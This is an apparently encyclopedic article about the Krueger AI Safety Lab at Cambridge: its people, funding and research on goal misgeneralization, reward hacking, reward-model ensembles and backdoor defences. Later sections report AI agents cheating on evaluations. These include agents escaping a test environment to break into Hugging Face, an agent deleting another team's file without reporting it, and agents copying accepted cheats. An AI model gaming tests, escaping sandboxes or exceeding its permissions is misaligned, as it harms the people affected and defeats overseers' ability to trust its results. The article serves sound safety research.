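# The Krueger AI Safety Lab at Cambridge: Research and Alumni

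## The Cambridge lab, its members and its move to Montréal

The Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL) was a research group in the engineering department of the University of Cambridge. David Krueger started it in June 2021, when he became an assistant professor there, and led it until he left for Canada in September 2024. It was part of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, a larger machine learning group. The lab studied deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) and how the resulting systems come to do things that nobody wanted.

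Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he first learned about deep learning in 2012, from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures, and thought it might produce superintelligent machines within a few decades. This worried him, so he went to Montréal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping to hear from experts why they did not fear human extinction. He said that almost nobody there was thinking about the risk, and that researchers who raised it feared for their careers.

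Krueger's later aims for the group follow from that. The University of Cambridge's website listed his interests as flawed rewards, aligning large general-purpose models, how networks learn and generalize, preventing socially harmful AI, and testing speculative worries about more advanced systems. All of this work was meant to reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his Cambridge years, he described the problem as one of global coordination and said technical research was unlikely to be decisive.

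Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a 2022 announcement that introduced two of Krueger's students, defines alignment as the problem of building generally intelligent systems that do what their operator wants. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and a reward function gives it points. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, to earn more points. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the reward function is usually a proxy that agrees with the intended goal only some of the time. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every scoop of dirt may clean well at first, then start tipping the dirt back out so it can earn points for scooping it up again.

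Even if a system's score is correct, its behaviour may change later. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained and those in which it is later used. A policy that did the right thing in training may do something else after such a shift. Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a narrower set of data, can also change behaviour. In a 2023 University of Cambridge interview, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, Krueger said it may be impossible to predict how a system will behave in use, especially if somebody fine-tunes it or combines it with other tools.

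### Start-up money

On 15 February 2021, before the lab opened, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, awarded Krueger the lab's first grant, $200,000 for computing. The same grantmakers now run the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which says they made the grant because a professor with a lab can train a steady flow of safety researchers and because this would be one of the first independent alignment groups in Europe. The group also had fewer than two GPUs (the processors on which neural networks train) per member, none of them state of the art. The fund describes the publications that followed as widely regarded as pioneering, but this is a funder's assessment of its own grant.

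A second, larger sum followed in April 2021, when the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine learning research. According to the foundation, it also made a separate grant of £5,000 to Usman Anwar for work with Krueger.

The two main grants total $450,000. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the computing for one frontier model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars and more than 100,000 GPUs. A group with KASL's budget could not train such a model, but it could prove theoretical results, train small agents, and test models that others had built.

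### Why a university?

Krueger had thought about this handicap before taking the job. In his early 2021 post *AI x-risk reduction*, he granted the main arguments for industry, which were that companies have more resources and fewer duties besides research, and that if a company builds the first AI with general human-level ability, its staff can influence how it does so.

Krueger weighed three considerations against this. The first was the number of people he could train. He quickly estimated about ten new researchers in five years at a university and about three in a company, but gave no data for either figure. The second was temperament. He did not much like coding, did not consider himself a theorist, had more ideas than he could pursue alone and disliked the prospect of having a boss. The third was freedom to speak. A professor has higher standing than a company scientist and, with tenure,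 a safer job, while companies tolerate little outspoken advocacy and would be unlikely to back government policy that threatened their business. Krueger already thought that radical governance measures were probably necessary.

He thought a main crux in choosing between academia and industry was when human-level AI might arrive. If it was more than five to ten years away, he thought academia was clearly the better choice, so the case for industry required real confidence in a very short timeline. He agreed with a reader that for someone just starting a doctorate, the range was ten or fifteen years.

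In reply to Krueger, a writer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, thought that the field grows more through research that opens up new problems than through direct mentoring, which students can get from ordinary doctoral programmes. The writer also suspected that earlier research matters more, which favours whichever place lets a person work faster, and found the freedom to speak the most persuasive part of Krueger's case. Another reader raised the issue of computing power, saying that companies had produced almost all the important language research of the previous three years, so a safety-minded professor might have no influence except through graduates who left for those companies. Krueger answered that academics could partner with industry or press for government money, and that he had more faith than most in toy problems. He conceded that people have more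 influence inside the project that will produce transformative AI than outside it, but added that it is hard to know which project that is.

In September 2022, a year into the job, Krueger returned to the question and argued that people should not plan only for the arrival date they think most likely. If AI came very soon, there might be nothing anyone could do, so effort could matter more in the worlds where it came later. One reader drew the opposite conclusion. If the field kept growing at its current pace, a twenty-year timeline would include almost a thousand times as much total work as a five-year one, so work aimed at the short timeline would be far scarcer. After allowing for the problem being more tractable with more time, the reader discounted delayed impact by a factor of about ten per decade; a second reader would have said three to five. The first reader noted that very effective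 field-building, which Krueger was betting on, compounds over the same twenty years and could make up the loss.

He had also supposed that working with large models was clunky even inside the companies, and that company leaders directed the big group projects. Someone replying on DeepMind's behalf said both were mostly false.

Part of the argument for universities is about standards rather than numbers. Much alignment research appears first on LessWrong, a web forum, where Krueger complained that its members had endorsed arguments with unstated assumptions and that this led machine learning researchers to dismiss the members. Transformer reports that when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Most of KASL's work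 reflects a preference for formal definitions and controlled experiments. But Krueger also told Transformer that many researchers now feel they must join a company to work on the best models, and that some feel work without access to such models is less relevant, a caveat he did not add in 2021.

### Students, interns and affiliates

Krueger ran the group without a research agenda, a term he found grandiose. In *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, an interview from his Cambridge years, he said his plan was to hire talented people who understood both machine learning and the problem, and who would be good company, and see what happened. He had seven doctoral students by then and let them direct their own projects. Seven students plus interns in a little over three years is about the pace he estimated in 2021, if one counts people when they start rather than when they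 finish.

By April 2022, Lauro Langosco was a doctoral student with Krueger, working on alignment and on how deep learning systems generalize and scale. He had studied mathematics at ETH Zürich and interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He led the group's paper on goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Usman Anwar, also Krueger's doctoral student, wanted to find out how people might convey rich and changing preferences to AI agents, particularly when several agents plan at once. Both received Open Philanthropy fellowships in 2022, in a class of eleven researchers who were given about $1.84 million in total over five years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid half of Anwar's share.

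Dmitrii Krasheninnikov contributed to both the lab's early and late work. He arrived with a master's degree from Amsterdam, after time at the same Berkeley centre and a year working on robotics and reinforcement learning at Sony AI in Zürich. The publications he lists from his Cambridge years, all written with Krueger, range from a 2022 paper that defined reward hacking, through two 2024 papers on language models, to 2025 studies of what a model's internal activity reveals. He has also worked with a second senior colleague, Rich Turner, on his doctoral research at Cambridge, which continued after Krueger left the university.

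Interns came for shorter stays. The ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*, a list from a training programme in AI safety and governance, has three of them:

| Intern | Home institution at the time | Fellowship project |
|---|---|---|
| Karim Abdel Sadek | University of Amsterdam (master's) | Choosing training environments so as to reduce goal misgeneralization |
| Joschka Braun | University of Tübingen (master's) | Limits of steering language models through their internal activity |
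| Itamar Pres | University of Michigan (undergraduate) | Steering several behaviours of a language model at once |

According to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, Fazl Barez was a research fellow in Oxford's Torr Vision Group, working on safety and interpretability, and was also affiliated with KASL and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

Authorship is a poor guide to who belonged to the lab, because some papers came out of a network of institutions that included KASL. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which CSER's *David Krueger* page lists among his work, has twenty-two authors, including Alan Chan (first author), Langosco, Krasheninnikov and Nitarshan Rajkumar.

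### From Cambridge to Montréal

In 2023 Krueger spent some months as a research director at the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government body that grew into the AI Security Institute. He worked there on methods for evaluating AI systems. That November he told the University of Cambridge that the science of such evaluations was immature. He said that developers mostly tested their own systems, or as he put it, marked their own homework, and that new ways of prompting a model might draw out dangerous abilities that earlier tests had missed.

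The same year he initiated the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed it. The statement was probably the most far-reaching thing Krueger did while at Cambridge, and it required no GPUs. It fits the 2021 argument that a professor's influence on other people may matter more than their research.

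Krueger left Cambridge in September 2024 and in November became an assistant professor in the department of computer science and operations research at the Université de Montréal. He is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec institute where he had trained, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

The Cambridge collaborators continued to publish together. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists a study in which Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung, Anwar, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Krueger asked whether an agent can learn to plan without having planning built in. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They looked inside its network for concepts that a planner would need, traced how these combined into a plan, and found that altering the plan inside the network changed the agent's moves. The agent also performed better when it had extra time to compute before acting, as a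 planner should. The evidence comes from one type of agent in one game, but it bears on the lab's central worry, because an agent that can plan towards a wrong goal is more dangerous than one that only reacts.

Neel Alex, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and Krueger studied backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model by altering some of its training data. Researchers had tested defences against one attack at a time, although data scraped from the internet may contain several. The three planted several backdoors in one image classifier with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images, and existing defences mostly failed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, attacks succeeded 63.44% of the time on average against those defences, but 7.98% against the three's own method, which tracks how the error on each training example changes during training. On the larger ImageNet-1k, their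 method cut the success rate from 88.57% to 15.61%.

Bruno Mlodozeniec, Turner, Krueger and others worked on the reverse problem of tracing a model's output back to its training data. They adapted a technique for estimating, without retraining the model, how an image generator's output would have changed if particular examples had been left out of its training data.

### Evitable and the call for a moratorium

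On 7 November 2025, Krueger announced a nonprofit, Evitable, and took leave from his faculty job for 2026 to run it. It aims to inform and organize the public against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Krueger's *AI is not inevitable* (2025) sets out the reasoning. He considers losing control of such systems a large risk, not a certainty, and says nobody should take that risk if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. He proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, with governments verifying the arrangement. Because the supply chain for these chips is very concentrated, he thinks the obstacles are political rather than technical. He compares his plan to the control of nuclear weapons, but admits that those weapons kept spreading. He responds that superintelligence does not exist yet, and that governments may be more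 willing to stop something nobody has. He does not know whether his plan is the best one, but says he has not heard a better one.

The new organization's funding appeal, Manifund's *Evitable*, concludes that most current AI safety research is unlikely to be enough if alignment turns out to be hard, which reflects on KASL's own line of work. The plan for 2026 was to begin with media appearances and message testing, then form coalitions with civil society groups, with the aim of making the US midterm elections a kind of referendum on frontier AI. Krueger was paying the costs himself when he wrote the appeal, and private donors had tentatively promised about $40,000. The appeal acknowledges that the campaign might attract no attention, or might turn AI risk into a partisan quarrel and damage the reputation of safety researchers generally.

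None of this required Krueger to change his mind about the science. While at Cambridge, he had already said in *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination* that he did not think alignment could be solved to the standard existential safety demands. He expected most of the danger to come from developers trading safety for performance when they build and release systems, and he thought people would need to agree not to build some of them. His sense of urgency did change. He told the Canadian committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted. In 2021, he had reckoned that the case for a university career stops being clear at about that timeline.

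By August 2026, AI companies had disclosed that their models had got around test restrictions and broken into other systems. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), Krueger said we should expect this, given how poorly anyone understands or controls such models. The next month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Krueger welcomed the call but thought the plans were too weak and too slow. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that he wanted an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

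## Proofs and simulated agents: wrong goals and reward hacking

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may become incompetent and get stuck or walk into an enemy, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues called the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The reward function in their experiments was correct throughout, but the agents learned to pursue something else. The team posted the paper in 2021 and published it the next year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

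To call a failure competent, one has to decide whether the agent is pursuing anything at all. The paper's definition takes a trajectory τ, the sequence of states an agent passes through and actions it takes, and compares two explanations of it. Either the agent is trying to maximise some unknown reward function R, or it is a "device" d, a fixed rule that optimises nothing. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over all the candidate reward functions or devices:

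p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is each candidate's weight before anyone sees the trajectory. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, its true reward is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. The definition has no threshold for low reward.

The distinction between agents and devices comes from earlier work by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who computed both quantities in a small grid world. A policy that always walked to the goal's old position was judged goal-directed with probability 0.9999, as was a policy that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for video games the researchers inferred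 the agents' goals from the agents' behaviour.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The games came from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates endless new levels so that agents cannot succeed by memorising them. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same points in every training level, so training did not favour one over the other.

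Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of training levels placed it randomly, and more randomness helped further. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins reached the coin slightly more often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin somewhat influenced their behavior.

The researchers also used two mazes. In one, they trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going there after they moved the cheese. Letting the cheese appear anywhere within a small region near the corner during training reduced this behavior, but agents kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large. In the other maze, they trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked its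 way. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training didn't distinguish between the two.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and traced their apparent preference for colour over shape to the colour channel each agent happened to use. A computer image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. When the test offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. Changing only the random seed, which fixes a training run's chance events, could change an agent's choice. The researchers warned that a finding about one trained model may not hold for the same model trained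 again.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where shape usually counted for more than colour across 108 agents. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. A simple model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. In all three studies, when training left the goal ambiguous, incidental features of the images, the network or the training history determined it.

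In the keys-and-chests game, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for opening chests even during training. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

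Langosco and colleagues then examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent: a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which learns to choose moves that the critic rates highly. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Even a critic with the correct goal would therefore not guarantee that the actor learned that goal.

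Jack Koch and Langosco independently thought of demonstrating the failure. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, brought the authors together, and Lee Sharkey devised the CoinRun test. Krueger joined after the first version was online. He proposed the definition in terms of agents and devices, suggested the experiment that widened the cheese's region, and did much of the writing. One of the two people who had the original idea became his student.

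These games prove that ordinary training with a correct reward can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. They cannot show how often this happens in larger systems, or which goals those systems would learn. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) gave a reason to expect wrong goals to matter more as systems improve. Suppose an agent plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and then scoring those outcomes. If the scoring is biased, better predictions make the agent better at getting the wrong thing, so research that improves competence in new situations could make the outcome worse. The paper argues for this but does not demonstrate it. The argument applies most clearly to agents that plan towards internally represented goals, and Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how far existing networks without an explicit planner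 do so.

### Training against the worst level

The 2% result suggests adding levels where the coin is away from the wall. But designers may not know which proxy their agent will learn, and so which levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied a way to find such levels automatically. Karim Abdel Sadek, who had been an intern in Cambridge, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts of Oxford led the work. Usman Anwar and Krueger, by then in Montréal, were among the co-authors.

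The method relies on regret, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets there. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and lies at the wall in 98% of training levels. A policy that always runs to the wall loses nothing in those levels and at most 10 points in each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Standard training maximises the average return, and if it stops within 0.2 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy. But the policy's regret in its worst level can be as high as 10. Minimax regret training, which minimises the worst-case regret, would then have to continue past this policy.

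Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is perfect by the proxy can fall more than C short of the best true return there. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and β of those after deployment. Training is never perfect, so the proof assumes it ends within a small distance ε of its target. If α is no larger than ε, standard training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than βC on average. By contrast, a policy within ε of minimax regret loses at most ε on average over any mixture of the levels.

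The guarantee relies on the proof's assumption that the agent can observe which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so its worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε on average. The negative result for standard training is weaker, because it shows only that the agent can learn the wrong goal. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to largely prevent this under standard training.

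The researchers tested this in practice with three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given standard training learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this.

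The regret-based methods add an adversary, a program that stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them. A basic adversary can only reuse levels that have turned up by chance, while a more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of them. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the right goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the levels. ACCEL did so in all three games at every share above zero that the team tested, if given the exact best score for each level.

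That proviso matters because current methods only approximate the ideal that the guarantee assumes. Designers seldom know the best possible score, so they usually substitute the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In keys and chests, an agent rarely scores well by luck when chests are scarce, so this estimate is too low and the levels that matter appear to have little regret. With such estimates, ACCEL did worse than standard training. The adversaries also struggled when distinguishing levels were very rare. When there were none to start from, the adversaries could find them only if ACCEL's alterations could create new ones.

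It also assumes that the reward function is right in the distinguishing levels. These levels are rare and odd, so a designer's reward is likely to be wrong in them. If the reward is wrong there, a perfect search for high regret would train the agent heavily on the designer's mistake.

### When is a flawed reward safe to maximise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when one can rule out harm from a flawed reward before training begins. Krueger and Joar Skalse of Oxford contributed equally, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of Cambridge also took part. By their definition, a true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that π′ has a higher proxy return than π but a lower true return. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and no increase in proxy return can lower the true return.

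Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is truly worth one point, but the designer may leave some rooms out of the proxy:

| Policy | True return | Return by a proxy that counts only the attic | Return by a proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

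The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. It ranks the same two policies equally and doesn't reverse the true order for any other choice of rooms.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected return of 0.5 by both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the second robot higher, even though its true return is lower.

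This happens in general because returns are linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Its return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count:

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction in which returns rise. If the available policies fill a solid region, a small step in any direction from an interior point reaches another available policy. If two rewards point in different directions, some such step raises one return and lowers the other. On such a set of policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

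Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still applies when considering only policies that do well by the proxy, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because both sets contain solid regions. They inferred that a reward for a narrow task cannot safely stand in for broad human values, and that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable. They recommended using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before release, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

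The paper also shows that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the set of policies is finite, as it is when the robot must either clean a room or not. Such a proxy can be found by starting with the true reward and gradually rotating its direction towards one that would reverse the order of two policies. The policies must tie before their order reverses. At that point the proxy no longer distinguishes between them, but it does not contradict the true reward's ranking.

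This theorem needed a small correction. Skalse and colleagues had required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. The case of two policies shows why this is needed. A proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse them, or make them tie, and a proxy that makes them tie is useless because it gives every policy the same return. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, which seems fair because the condition excludes only degenerate cases.

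The same paper derives the negative result again from a more general theorem, which also covers agents that plan with an imperfect model of their surroundings. Even with a correct reward, an agent using such a model can rank a worse policy above a better one. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward on finite sets do not guarantee a safe model.

### Worse than what?

Skalse and colleagues conceded that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find them. The definition also treats policies that the proxy underrates the same as those it overrates. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy return and a high true return, but there is no need to worry that training will find that policy. Training on a hackable proxy therefore may not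 lead to hacking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that hardly any realistic proxy could pass the test. They instead defined reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Among human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. But in a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely to join it.

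This definition leads to a remedy, because the correlation breaks down where the base policy seldom goes. Let r be the correlation, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's visit counts depart from those of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, with gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy's true return has improved. Training can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker. In the traffic simulator, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, the base policy's true return was −2.28 thousand. Training on the proxy alone worsened it to −57.38 thousand, while adding the penalty improved it to −1.15 thousand. Training directly on the true reward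 reached −0.93 thousand. The result with the penalty used the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who cannot see the true reward would have to estimate that strength.

Others have since addressed two weaknesses of this approach. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, objected that it relies on one fixed proxy. They trained agents against the worst reward function that still had the assumed correlation with the proxy, and obtained better worst-case returns in their tests. The approach also needs a decent base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, considered cases where no high-performing base policy is available. They collected preferences between the behaviour of the proxy-trained agent and that of a mediocre policy,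 and used them to correct the proxy where it had scored bad behaviour too highly.

Choosing a base policy makes the definition usable, but the result then depends on that choice. The same mediocre behaviour counts as reward hacking when compared with a good base policy but not with a poor one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. An agent that falls below that baseline does harm, though the harm may be as minor as a broken vase. To measure how severe the harm is, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer an agent brings the world to that point, the more of what people have built it has undone. By this standard, a policy with high regret, or one trained on a hackable proxy, might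 still leave people better off than no agent at all.

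## Experiments on language models

A designer wrote the reward functions in those proofs and games. For chatbots, companies usually learn the reward from people instead, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Companies then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is a proxy, beyond some point its score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

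### Five reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar and Krueger were at Cambridge, and the fourth author, Robert Kirk, was at University College London. Because human annotators are expensive, the team followed earlier work by Leo Gao and co-authors and used a large "gold" reward model in their place. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote two answers to each instruction. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, scored both answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on the resulting preferences. Human annotators agree only 60–75% of the time, so the team also made a version of the data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

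Each ensemble had five proxy models, which trained on the same data but with different random seeds. One can simply average their scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest of the five instead, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean of the five scores − λ × variance of the five scores

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose all five models give one answer 2 points, while a second answer gets 1 point from four of them and 9 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.6, because of one outlier. Its worst-case score is only 1, and with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is about −2.5, so the first answer ranks higher under both cautious methods.

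The researchers tried two ways to get a high score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Sampling up to n = 12,500 took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model itself in many small steps. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's answers drift from what the original model would have written. This penalty serves the same purpose as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from a base policy.

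With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (up to 70% in the abstract). Neither cautious method overoptimized at all, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. The percentages are based on the gold model's score, which has no natural unit, so a 75% gain does not mean that people would like the answers 75% more.

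Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty twenty times as large, which significantly reduced performance. The cautious methods may have helped by limiting disagreement within the ensemble. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained against the ensemble's average, but only about 20% under the uncertainty penalty.

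Worst-case optimization protects against an overrated answer only if at least one of the five reward models does not overrate it. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they could easily share a mistake. Wrong labels scattered through the data do not test well for shared mistakes. If real annotators consistently favoured long answers, for example, every model in the ensemble would learn to favour them too. The reward models also stayed fixed, and Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining them on new human feedback.

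A later paper, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), reduced the computation the method needs by replacing three separate reward models with one that has three output heads, each giving its own score. It did about as well as the full ensemble on the gold score, with one pass through the training data instead of three.

### Cheating in 2026 models

AI models still exploit tests despite better reward models. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

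In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The rates below come from the tracker and, for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA.

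| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, but the rates do not show why, because a run would count as failed whatever the cause. Training may have rewarded the agent only for freeing space. The reward may have been right but the agent learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did, or the agent may just have failed to check who was using the file.

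The rate of cheating also depends on what an agent has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A model's low rate of cheating when its agents work alone may therefore not predict how it behaves in a team.

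*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating also makes ability harder to measure, because a model that exploits a test may appear to have solved it. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible. Confirming this would require varying those techniques while holding everything else fixed, as Coste and colleagues could with their small models.

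### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Developers also rely on fine-tuning to stop a model from doing harmful things it learned in pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines whether fine-tuning removes the old capability or only hides it. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, of the University of Michigan and Harvard, conceived the project, Samyak Jain led the experiments at Cambridge, and Krueger was the main senior adviser.

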